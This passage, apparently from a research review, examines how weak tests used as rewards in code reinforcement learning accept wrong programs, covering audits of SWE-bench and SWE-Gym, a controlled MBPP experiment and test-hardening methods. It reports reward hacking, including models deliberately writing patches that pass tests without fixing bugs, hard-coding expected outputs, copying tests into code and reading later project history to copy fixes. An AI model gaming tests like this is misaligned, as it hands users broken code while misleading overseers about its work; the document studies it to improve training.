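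Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. When the team inspected its new tests by hand, it found tests for 53 tasks that required details specific to the developers' own solution. One required some printed text to be no longer than 42 characters, only because the developers happened to choose that limit. The team corrected these tests before arriving at the 19.8% figure. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

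Harder tasks do not seem to come with better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, and strengthened the tests for 97 of them. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### What reward suites accept

A model under training might find weaknesses in the tests that ordinary attempts don't reveal. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by asking a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. The model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the start of the reference fix. A task counted as "hackable" if one of these patches passed and behaved differently from the reference fix.

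Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the attacker, could hack 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8%. Some of the patches were crude, such as a Django patch that returned the literal text the test expected, whatever the input. These percentages measure how many tasks a determined attacker can cheat on, so they are not comparable with the shares of wrong patches in the other audits.

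Without the reference fix, which a model in training wouldn't see either, Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on 32.0% of the tasks. In this setting, 28 of its 91 passing patches were correct fixes, although the instructions had asked for fake ones. Rajan suggests that repairing a small bug is often the shortest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have memorised some of the fixes. Where repair is the shortest way, a test reward pushes models towards it even if the test suite is weak.

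Rajan also checked patches that had been included in training data because they passed tests. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Agents were recorded working on these tasks, and the runs whose patches passed the tests were used to train another model. That model learned by imitating the selected runs, not by reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which patches it learned from.

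Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes by running both on inputs chosen by a model. The two behaved differently on some input for 60.7% of the patches, and on a case described in the issue for 19.4%. A model then reviewed that 19.4% and judged 60 patches wrong (6.9% of the 873). Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in the order of their output. One of the wrong patches loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers (programs that split text into symbols), and another removed a security check for an encrypted connection. With a second model as reviewer, the estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the patches.

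The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another collection of training tasks, and a similar procedure gave 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of agent runs from Nvidia.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Passing patches | What counts as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 1,854 | Two models agree, and a script confirms that the patch broke something | 26.1% |
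| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | The patch fails a strengthened test | 19.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 877 | People judge a sample, and the result is extrapolated | 11.0% |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | 873 | The patch differs on a case in the issue, and a model judges it wrong | 6.9% |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | 485 | As for SWE-smith | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | As for SWE-smith, with stricter review | 2.3% |

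The highest and lowest figures in the table come from audits that define a wrong patch in nearly opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues count damage to behaviour that was right before the patch, which an issue seldom mentions. Rajan counts only errors on cases that the issue describes. The pandas patch that ignores `into=` would count in Zhang and colleagues' audit, but in Rajan's only if the issue had mentioned that argument. A patch that fixes half of the reported problem would count only in Rajan's. Because each audit leaves out much of what the other includes, the real share of wrong patches in either collection is probably higher than the table shows.

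The tasks and models differ too. SWE-smith's bugs are small and artificial, and often have an obvious repair, while SWE-Gym's come from real issues. A fairly small model wrote the SWE-Gym patches, but model size can't explain the whole gap, because the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified also had a high share of wrong patches when checked with Yu and colleagues' tests.

The standard of proof matters at least as much. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches on the DeepSWE benchmark and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Confirmation required a difference on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews. TestJack, another 2026 audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it used different models and attempts. It wrote new tests for requirements that a patch might violate and kept a test only if the reference fix passed it.

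## A controlled experiment: training on weak tests and on stronger ones

The audits count the wrong programs that pass, but they don't measure how rewarding those programs affects a model. In the first version of the audit, from June 2026, Rajan did not claim that fixing weak tests improves training. Rajan proposed, as the next experiment, training on repaired tasks and on the original ones with the same amount of computation. In July, Chuyifei Zhang of Beijing Jiaotong University published an experiment of this kind, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The weak tests rewarded a lot of wrong code, but models trained on them did almost as well on new tasks as models trained on much stronger tests.

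### Two test suites for the same tasks

The tasks come from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems). *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MBPP as 974 entry-level problems collected by Google, each with three tests. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string.

Three tests leave a lot unchecked, so the EvalPlus project took some of the tasks, generated about 105 more tests for each on average, and released the result as MBPP+. EvalPlus gets some test inputs from a language model and makes others by altering existing inputs, then runs a reference solution on them to get the expected outputs (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*).

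Each model went through two sets of five training runs. In one set, a program earned a reward if it passed all the original tests. In the other, it earned a reward if it passed all the extra tests, called the hardened tests here. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the amount of computation and the five random seeds, one for each run in a set. Every run used GRPO for 400 steps, with eight programs per group and no KL penalty.

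The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. A full repeat of the experiment used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are slightly smaller and come from other developers.

The hardened tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them. On 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks in the study, the two suites have no test in common, so a program can pass the hardened tests and still fail an original one. Across the three model families, only 1.25% of the programs that earned a reward under the hardened tests failed the original tests.

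After training, all the models attempted the same held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and every program was graded on the extra tests, regardless of which suite the model was trained on.

Chuyifei Zhang preregistered the main questions, analyses and thresholds by recording them before the relevant data existed. The comparison on held-out tasks was one of these planned analyses, so its result is confirmatory. Most of the evidence about the kind of errors that earned a reward is exploratory, because it comes from analyses chosen afterwards, when it is easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

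### Predicting where wrong code would earn a reward

Before training, the study measured how leaky each task's original tests were. The base model wrote 16 programs for each task, and each program ran against both the original tests and the extra ones. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4. If none passes the original tests, the task gets no leakiness score.

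In this study, a false positive is any program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. For the Qwen model, 77 of the 250 training tasks had some leakiness. During training on the original tests, false positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those 77 tasks and 2.1% on the rest.

Leakier tasks also tended to produce more false positives. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives in training was 0.80, where 1 means both measures rank the tasks in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. After adjusting for task difficulty, the correlation was 0.79. Both this correlation and the gap between leaky and clean tasks are confirmatory results.

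We would expect a high correlation if the model makes roughly the same errors after training as before. The audit and the training runs sample programs for the same tasks, and the model changes only a little in between. The result is therefore less impressive as a forecast than it looks, but developers can still use it to find which tests need work, since one round of sampling takes little compute. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives.

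The audit is less reliable when it finds nothing. Programs written during training exposed weaknesses in 74 tasks where the audit had found none. For those tasks, the audit typically had only 14 passing samples to examine, too few to catch an uncommon error.

### How much of the rewarded code was wrong

In the five Qwen runs on the original tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. That is 8.82% of all the programs sampled and about 15% of those that earned a reward.

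Not all of these programs have bugs, because MBPP+ itself has errors. The reference solution for the task about capital letters can overwrite the longest run with a later, shorter one. For "Aaa", it returns 0 instead of 1. Of the task's 102 extra tests, 48 have the wrong expected answer, so a correct program fails them. Another task specifies an integer input, but three of its extra tests use floating-point numbers such as 1000000.0. Other task descriptions leave the right answer unclear. For example, the description of a task to check whether brackets are balanced doesn't specify what to return for an empty string.

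All 2,821 programs therefore went through a review under written rules. A program didn't count as wrong if it failed only because of a faulty test, an ambiguous description or a time limit. The review confirmed that 1,342 programs (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs belong to a few tasks. Confirmed wrong programs make up about 7% of all programs that earned a reward.

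The first version of the rules gave 68.84%. The figure fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as the review found more faults in the extra tests and added rules, each of which could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong. Two earlier attempts to validate the labels on small samples had failed. In the second, 6 of the 20 programs that had been labelled as wrong were not wrong. The final count is exploratory and depends on one person's judgments, so it is best reported as "about half".

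DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong model, could often tell the two smaller models' wrong programs from correct ones by reading them, without running them. Given one confirmed wrong program and one genuine pass, it would rate the wrong one as more suspect about 89% of the time. For false positives it had written itself, the figure was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop could come from differences between the two sets of programs rather than leniency towards its own work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested for such leniency, but the results were inconclusive.

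### Groups in which every pass was a false positive

In some GRPO groups, training reinforced only faulty programs. Of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, 11.9% had only false positives among their passes. Only about half of the false positives were confirmed bugs, so the share of groups that reinforced only faulty code was probably well below 11.9%.

| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
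|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and false positives | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| False-positive share on leaky tasks, minus the share on other tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong code | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was a false positive | Exploratory | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

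Llama's higher share of wrong code doesn't mean that weak tests harmed it more. Its false positives had the least thorough review, and some of the failures came from code that wasn't valid Python.

Correct programs were rare on fully leaky tasks. Among groups in which some programs earned a reward and others didn't, only 14.9% contained a program that passed both suites, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks. Hardened tests can't help much on fully leaky tasks, because most groups would then contain only failures and have no effect on the model.

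### Whether training taught the models new errors

A model can collect reward from weak tests without learning anything about them, because it keeps making the same mistakes as before and some of them pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* calls this selection. The alternative is learned exploitation, in which the model learns which mistakes pass and makes more of them. That would be more worrying, because the share of wrong code should then grow during training.

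The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow during training. In the Qwen runs, it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be noise. It stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The equations by Rad and colleagues predict that wrong programs disappear when tests separate right programs from wrong ones on average, and only the DeepSeek runs moved in that direction.

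The base models also made the same mistakes. The study sampled new programs from all three base models on 11 tasks that kept producing false positives. Among the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, it counted how many gave the output typical of false positives in training. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the base models' false positives gave that output at least as often as the trained models' did. Combining the three model families in other ways gives 7 or 10 tasks instead of 9.

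Five of the 11 tasks weaken this comparison, because the review of the Qwen programs attributed most of their failures to something other than a bug. In one of them, the task about capital letters, the "typical wrong output" is often the right answer. But the result holds on five of the other six tasks, so it doesn't depend on these five.

On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A model that had learned a trick for the task would probably have kept producing the same program. A search through the false positives of all three model families found no signs of cheating on the tests. For DeepSeek and Llama, the study also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to false positives and to genuine passes of similar length, and detected no extra shift towards the false positives.

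All of this evidence is exploratory, and 400 steps may be too few for exploitation to appear. Chuyifei Zhang therefore preregistered a longer experiment with 12 new runs of 800 steps, three for each pairing of a model (DeepSeek or Llama) with a test suite. The main measure was the share of groups in which every pass was a false positive. None of the runs showed a clear rise in this share, although the models kept getting better at writing programs that passed both suites.

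The DeepSeek result is fairly reliable because those runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs varied more and would have missed a rise of about four points more than half the time.

The flat rate also calls for caution because the model saw each task only a few times. Each 400-step run sampled about 6,400 programs, or 800 groups of eight, for 250 tasks. That is about three groups per task, or about six in the longer runs. In the earlier calculation without a KL penalty, the more common of two passing programs increases its lead, but only over many updates that favour it. A flat rate after three to six visits is therefore good evidence that nothing dramatic happens early, but weak evidence about a run that returns to the same tasks dozens of times.

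### The effect on held-out tasks

Judged by reward on the training tasks, the runs with weak tests looked clearly better. In the Qwen runs on the original tests, 49.97% of the sampled programs passed both suites and another 8.82% were false positives, which passed only the original tests, so 58.79% earned a reward. In the runs on the hardened tests, 50.42% earned a reward. False positives account for the entire 8.37-point difference.

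On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the hardened tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The upper 95% confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. Five other ways of calculating the limit gave values between 0.70 and 1.07. The overall results for DeepSeek and Llama also stayed within the margin, but the Llama results for MBPP tasks alone varied too much to do so.

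About 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives, yet replacing the tests with a suite more than thirty times as large barely improved performance on new tasks. This weakens the case for drawing large practical conclusions from the argument about test rewards.

However, the margin was wide relative to how little the models learned. Training on either suite raised the Qwen model's pass rate by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 or 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data don't rule out, would be between a quarter and a half of those gains. With only five runs of each kind, the study couldn't reliably detect a true difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

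Faults in the extra tests may also have hidden some of the benefit. On the task about capital letters, a correct program earned no reward under the hardened tests. The extra tests for the held-out tasks come from the same project and may also reject some correct programs. The experiment compares a weak suite with a much stricter but imperfect one, and a suite with fewer faults might have shown a larger benefit.

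An average over 292 tasks could also hide damage to a few. For the Qwen model, 47 of the held-out MBPP tasks had some leakiness. On these, the models trained on the hardened tests were ahead by 1.60 points, while on the 81 other MBPP tasks there was almost no difference. This would fit with weak tests doing local harm, but the result is fragile because five tasks account for 60% of the difference. In the DeepSeek runs, the models trained on the original tests were ahead instead, by 1.39 points, and the Llama result was too uncertain to support either pattern. The analysis was also exploratory, and the design can't show whether weak tests caused the difference.

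### How far the result extends

Earlier work had suggested that training can tolerate imperfect tests. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained on MBPP with randomly flipped rewards and saw little damage with up to 15% of the rewards wrong. But random flips tend to cancel out, whereas a fixed test suite repeats the same errors, so the same tolerance might not apply.

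*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a faulty checker depends less on how often it is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. The survey classes the result from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* as a case of errors that a model can't exploit. At the other extreme, an arithmetic experiment used a checker that could wrongly pass an answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

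Small models can learn such tricks in programming too. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on MBPP and a second set of problems, with the tests visible in the prompt. The model learned to copy the tests into its code, and its pass rate rose to 92.0%.

That trick works on every task, whereas the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task. A bug in handling empty lists passes the tests on one task and fails them on another, so no single habit works everywhere. This probably helps explain why the false positives didn't spread. It also makes "can't exploit" too strong a label for one experiment with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might notice what kinds of cases tests usually leave out, and this experiment doesn't rule that out.

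The study is also a single-author preprint. Language models wrote and ran the training and analysis code and drafted the text. The author made every ruling on the false positives, and assistants from a second model family repeated several of the analyses. The public release includes rollout logs and analysis scripts, so other researchers can recompute the main figures, but rulings by other people would help check the 47.57%.

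The largest limitation may be the tasks. An MBPP solution is a short function with no surrounding code to break or imitate. An existing codebase has far more behaviour that tests can fail to check. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on repository tasks from SWE-Gym, 29.0% of a sample of 300 passing patches were false positives. That is about twice the share in the Qwen runs, under a stricter definition.

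## Whether adding tests makes models repair more

If the argument is right, adding a test should let training correct a class of bug that it couldn't correct before, as the test for n = 0 did in the log example. A model trained on stronger tests should therefore write fewer of the bugs those tests detect. Two studies of coding agents tried this in autumn 2026. One found a clear gain on held-out tasks, but in the other the model hardly adapted to the new tests.

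### A gain from stronger tests on the same tasks

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched three public collections of training tasks for weak tests. They began with 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual checks on the original code and the reference fix. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them against the tests. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

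Some of these suites checked almost nothing. Pillow, a Python image library, used to raise an error when a user inverted a pure black-and-white image. The only test for the fix inverted such an image but did not check the result, so a patch passed even though it returned the image unchanged.

The same 27-billion-parameter model then strengthened the tests by adding new ones or tightening old ones. Every check had to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour. The new suite also had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix.

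One task is to add support for whole directories to doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation. A patch could pass all 49 original tests even if it looked only for files ending in `.md` or `.rst` and ignored the file types the user had configured. One of the new tests checks that the tool processes a custom file type and skips an `.rst` file that the user has excluded.

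Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. The issues, code and reference fixes were the same in both runs. After 200 updates, the model trained on the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of the held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model trained on the original tests reached a best score of 55.5% over 350 updates.

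Progress on the training tasks, by contrast, appeared to favor the original tests. The training software permanently retires a task once all eight attempts in a group pass. By update 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and only 29.0% with the strengthened ones. Liu and colleagues take the difference as an estimate of how much of the apparent success was false. They acknowledge in their appendix, however, that the two models were writing different patches by then, so the difference also reflects what each had learned.

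Because the tasks are identical, this is the best evidence so far that stronger tests improve training on repository tasks. But each test suite was used in only one run, and a lead of 3.6 points could be due to chance. In the SWE-Gym study, three runs on the same tasks with the same tests scored between 58.1% and 62.3% on a similar benchmark. The run with stronger tests was ahead at every checkpoint the two runs shared, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

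There is also little direct proof that each new suite catches a bug that the old one missed. Liu and colleagues later added a check for this, but they had run it on only 20 tasks.

### Little change on the tasks with new tests

Zhang and colleagues had confirmed false positives in SWE-Gym by running counterexample scripts, and they turned these scripts into tests. They kept a test only if it passed on the original code and on the reference fix, failed on the wrong patch it came from, and accepted every passing patch that the audit had not counted as wrong. After a further check against patches from training, they had 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 training tasks.

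These rules protect correct patches, but they exclude many of the tasks that most need better tests. Another 81 tasks had false positives but received no new tests. For most of them, every passing patch except the reference fix was a false positive, so no independent patch could confirm that a new test was fair. GRPO is most likely to reinforce only faulty code on tasks like these.

The rules also removed useful tests elsewhere. For one task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of the seven distinct patches that passed were wrong. The rules kept only one of the five tests built from those wrong patches, and that test rejects one of the five.

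The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 512 tasks three times with the new tests and three times without them. Each run lasted 80 updates, enough to visit each task two or three times. On the 143 tasks that had new tests, the model's training reward was about 13 points lower in the runs that used them.

Adding tests makes grading stricter, so the reward can fall even if the model learned nothing from them. To measure this effect, the team took the passing patches from two of the runs without the new tests and regraded them with the new tests included. This alone lowered the reward by 13.2 and 14.5 points. Compared with these regraded results, the models trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often.

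If training had removed all the bugs that the new tests detect, the gain could have been 13 or 14 points. The models achieved about 3% of that gain in one run and 12% in the other. Both figures are averages over the whole run, including the first updates, when the models had had little time to learn, so the effect at the end may have been somewhat larger.

A new test can make training lower the probability of a faulty patch instead of raising it, but this makes a difference only if the bug comes up again. The bug in the pandas patch that ignored the `into=` argument matters in only one function of one library, and the model returned to each task only once or twice more. To do better across all 143 tasks, the model would have needed a more general habit, such as checking how other code uses a function before changing it, and it seems to have acquired very little of one in 80 updates.

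The bugs also persisted in the runs that never used the new tests. Throughout training, about 19% of the passing patches on these tasks would have failed those tests.

### Why an ordinary benchmark can't show fewer hidden bugs

On held-out tasks, the models trained with the new tests scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The increase on SWE-bench Pro comes from a single run that scored 61.6%, while the other two scored about 55%.

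Even a large reduction in false positives might not have appeared in these scores, because both benchmarks grade patches with their ordinary tests, which accept many wrong ones. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and writes 50 correct patches, 12 wrong patches that pass and 38 that fail, for a score of 62. If training turns six of the 12 into correct patches, false positives fall by half but the score stays at 62. If those six fail the tests instead, the score falls to 56.

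To detect the improvement, researchers would have to grade the held-out patches with stronger tests than the benchmark's own, such as those Yu and colleagues wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The MBPP experiment graded its small functions this way, but neither repository study did.

The same limit applies to the gain in *Arctic-SWE*. The model trained on strengthened tests passed more of the benchmark's ordinary tests, so it probably solved more issues. The score doesn't measure whether its passing patches contained fewer hidden bugs.

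### What might reconcile the two results

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Tasks with stronger tests | All 4,889 | 143 of 512 |
| Main target of the new tests | Patches that don't really solve the issue | Patches that break something else |
| False positives caught | Not measured | About a quarter |
| Length of training | Up to 350 updates | 80 updates |
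| Runs per test suite | One | Three |
| Held-out difference | At least 3.6 points | −0.1 and +1.1 points |

The kind of bug that the new tests catch may explain much of the difference in held-out scores. In *Arctic-SWE*, the new tests mostly reject shortcuts and partial fixes. A model that learns to avoid these will resolve more issues, which is what the benchmark's fail-to-pass tests measure. The SWE-Gym counterexamples can detect only damage to behaviour that was already correct in the original code. Avoiding such damage improves the code but raises the score only where one of the benchmark's existing tests covers the damaged behaviour.

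This doesn't explain why the SWE-Gym model adapted so little to the tests on its own training tasks, but the amount of training might. With 16 tasks per update, as in the main *Arctic-SWE* runs, 200 updates train the model on 3,200 groups of attempts, all graded with strengthened tests. The whole SWE-Gym run had 1,280 groups, and only about 360 of them were for tasks with new tests.

The new SWE-Gym tests also missed most of the false positives that arose during training, so the model could still be rewarded for them. In a sample of these, the new tests caught 25.3%. Another 51.7% were on tasks without new tests, and the remaining 23% were on tasks that had new tests but passed them anyway. On the tasks that had new tests, then, the tests caught only about half of the wrong patches that the old tests had accepted.

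Finally, *Arctic-SWE* retires tasks that the model appears to have mastered. If eight attempts pass a weak suite without solving the issue, the task is removed and the model can no longer learn the real solution from it. Weak tests in that setup therefore reduce practice as well as rewarding bad code. The SWE-Gym recipe differs mainly in that it kept returning to the same tasks. Part of the gain from adding tests in *Arctic-SWE* may come from avoiding early retirement, in which case the gain would be smaller in training that keeps every task.

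Neither study varied these factors separately, so they remain possible explanations. Chance is another, given the single runs behind the larger result.

### Earlier evidence that weak tests do damage

An older experiment found a much larger effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, trained Nvidia models on competitive programming problems with tests chosen to cover edge cases. When they mixed in problems with weaker tests, including some from the training set of another model, DeepCoder, accuracy on held-out problems dropped suddenly partway through training.

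The team suspects that the model had learned to ignore edge cases, or to write brute-force solutions that are too slow for large inputs. Weak tests would reward both habits, but the stronger evaluation tests would penalise them. These habits apply to many problems, so a model has more chances to learn them than to learn a mistake about one pandas argument. But the team did not test this explanation. The added problems may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their tests, which makes the experiment weaker than one that changes only the tests.

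*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) studied systematic errors, the kind that a fixed test suite makes. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, rejecting correct answers mainly delays learning, while accepting wrong ones can stop it or make it collapse. In the MBPP experiment, learning neither stopped nor collapsed, although the weak tests rewarded many false positives. Learning can therefore collapse with weak tests, but the share of wrong code that earns a reward doesn't predict whether it will.

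### Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes

A new test helps only if it checks for the right behaviour. The *Arctic-SWE* audit found 3,143 tasks (17.6%) whose tests reject a patch that solves the issue. In one task, the help text of a Microsoft Azure tool left out an option. A patch that added the option to the printed text received no reward, because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

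The SWE-Gym study measured how unfair tests affect training and found a clearer effect than from adding tests. Zhang and colleagues compared the original tasks with an audited set of the same size and similar difficulty, made by removing tasks with unfair tests or repairing the issue text. Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs.

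One of the original tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue was a request for one function to return long lists in pages, but the tests required the same change in a second function that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only because of the second function. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded. GRPO therefore pushed the model towards doing more than the issue requested.

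Developers often deal with bad tasks by dropping those that the model never solves. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. But a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the model, so these tasks do little harm beyond wasting computation. Tasks that the model sometimes solves are more harmful, because an unfair test can determine which attempts count as better. A filter based on pass rate keeps these tasks, and in the experiment such a filter gave no average gain over the original set.

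The audited and original sets share only 314 of their 512 tasks, so the improvement combines the effects of removing, repairing and replacing tasks. This improvement is also easier to see on a benchmark than a reduction in false positives, because the score rises when a correct fix that used to fail now passes, but not when a wrong patch that used to pass is now correct.

A developer who adds tests to catch more bugs may also add unfair requirements, as Yu and colleagues did before they corrected their tests. Adding an unfair test makes training worse if the harm it does exceeds the benefit of catching another bug.

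### Making tests from known bugs

Random inputs are a poor way to find rare bugs, so most recent methods start from faulty code and look for tests that expose it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, do this for programming contests. Their method, RobustTests, has five main steps:

1. A language model writes many faulty solutions to a problem. The method keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all of them.
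2. If several solutions pass and fail the same tests, it keeps only one of them.
3. A language model reads a batch of the faulty solutions and writes new tests meant to break them.
4. Software rejects inputs that violate the problem's rules, runs a reference solution to get the expected outputs, and discards any test that none of the faulty solutions fails.
5. An algorithm groups the remaining tests by which faulty solutions they catch, then selects from every group so that the final suite covers different mistakes.

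The last step matters because a hundred tests that catch the same mistake are little more useful than one. The team trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on about 3,300 problems. With RobustTests, it scored 68.39% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, compared with 65.41% after training on the original tests. RobustTests also changes the reward formula to give a little partial credit, but most of the gain came from the tests, since the model still scored 67.84% without that change. Three other ways of generating tests gave scores between 65.25% and 66.21%, so simply having more tests is not enough to produce the same gain.

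RobustTests first discards any solution that passes all the existing tests, because most such solutions are probably correct. This also discards the false positives, so the new tests come from bugs that the old tests could already detect. They catch hidden bugs only if those bugs happen to cause failures on similar inputs. The SWE-Gym method avoids this problem by starting from confirmed false positives, but its search takes much more compute.

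A fixed collection of faulty programs also becomes outdated as the model improves and makes different mistakes. UTRL (2025) deals with this by training a test-writing model and a program-writing model against each other. The first earns a reward when its tests expose faults in the second's programs, and the second earns a reward when its programs pass the tests. Once the second model stops making a certain mistake, tests for that mistake no longer earn a reward, so the first model has to look for other mistakes to test for.

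This kind of contest needs an outside standard of correctness. Otherwise, the test writer could defeat every program by demanding a wrong answer. In programming competitions, a reference solution usually serves as that standard, because the problem statement specifies the output for every valid input. An issue in an existing project rarely specifies the correct behavior so fully, so tests based on the developers' fix may reject other correct fixes.

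### What more tests can't reach

The number of things to test grows much faster than the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could run a visible test suite, which checked features one at a time, and revise their code as often as the budget allowed. A hidden suite then checked combinations of the same features, which the written specification also required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

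The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for improvements. Gaps were larger for bigger programs, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gaps.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but that term is too strong for much of it. Combining features is difficult, and an agent may fail at it without exploiting anything. Weaker models had larger gaps, which lack of skill would also produce. Some cases were plainly exploits, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The experiment also didn't train the agents, so it shows what they do when visible tests guide their work, not what a test reward would teach them.

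The average SpecBench task has 59 visible tests. A program with 59 features has 1,711 pairs of features, and far more combinations of three or four. Developers can test the most important combinations, but a model can earn full reward while many of the untested ones fail.

One response is to rank the passing programs by quality, as Liu and colleagues describe Xiaomi doing with a grader for its model MiMo-V2.6. A group in which every attempt passes can then still produce a useful update. But models can learn to exploit a learned grader, as DeepSeek had found. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) claims more generally that no fixed reward is sufficient.

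Tests also can't distinguish a correct repair that a model wrote from one it copied. The environments for many training tasks contain the project's full history, including the developers' later fix. In one run of a 9-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that the share of attempts that looked through this later history rose from about 5% at update 10 to 99% by update 200. A model that copies the developers' fix would pass even a perfect test suite and earn the reward, but it has learned to find a repair rather than write one. Liu and colleagues stopped this by deleting the later history before training.

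## Whether learning from tested behaviour carries over to untested behaviour

The argument that training preserves the relative odds of passing programs leaves out the effect of shared parameters. Because the model uses the same parameters for every task, a habit learned on one task, such as checking for empty input, can spread to others. The model has no access to the hidden tests, so at best it can predict from the task description where such a check will be needed. If habits do spread, having a test for a given bug in every task may matter less than having one in enough of the training tasks.

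### An edge case that matters in 300 tasks and is tested in 60

Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks, and in 300 of them a program will crash or give a wrong answer on empty input unless it checks for it. Only 60 of the 300 tasks have a test with empty input. Before training, the model writes the check in 20% of its programs, and 80% of its programs are right in every other respect.

On the 60 tested tasks, programs with the check pass 80% of the time and programs without it never pass. On the other 240, both kinds pass 80% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly a GRPO group pushes a model towards one of two options. If a group has n samples and the model takes the option with probability h, the expected push is

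(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (average reward with the option − average reward without it).

The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For groups of eight, the first three factors come to 7 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12. Each tested task gives a push of 1.12 × 0.8, or about 0.9, towards writing the check. The 240 untested tasks give no push on average, so they don't offset it.

Suppose training raises the rate of checking on the tested tasks to 90%. A model that writes one program for each of the 240 untested tasks will still leave out the check on 192 of them if none of the increase carries over, on 108 if half of it does, and on 24 if all of it does. A calculation that treats each task separately would not include this improvement.

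If no test on any task exposes a defect, avoiding it earns no extra reward, so there is no rewarded habit of avoiding it that could carry over to other tasks. For example, if 300 tasks build database queries from user input and no test tries a malicious input, safe and unsafe programs earn the same reward on all 300.

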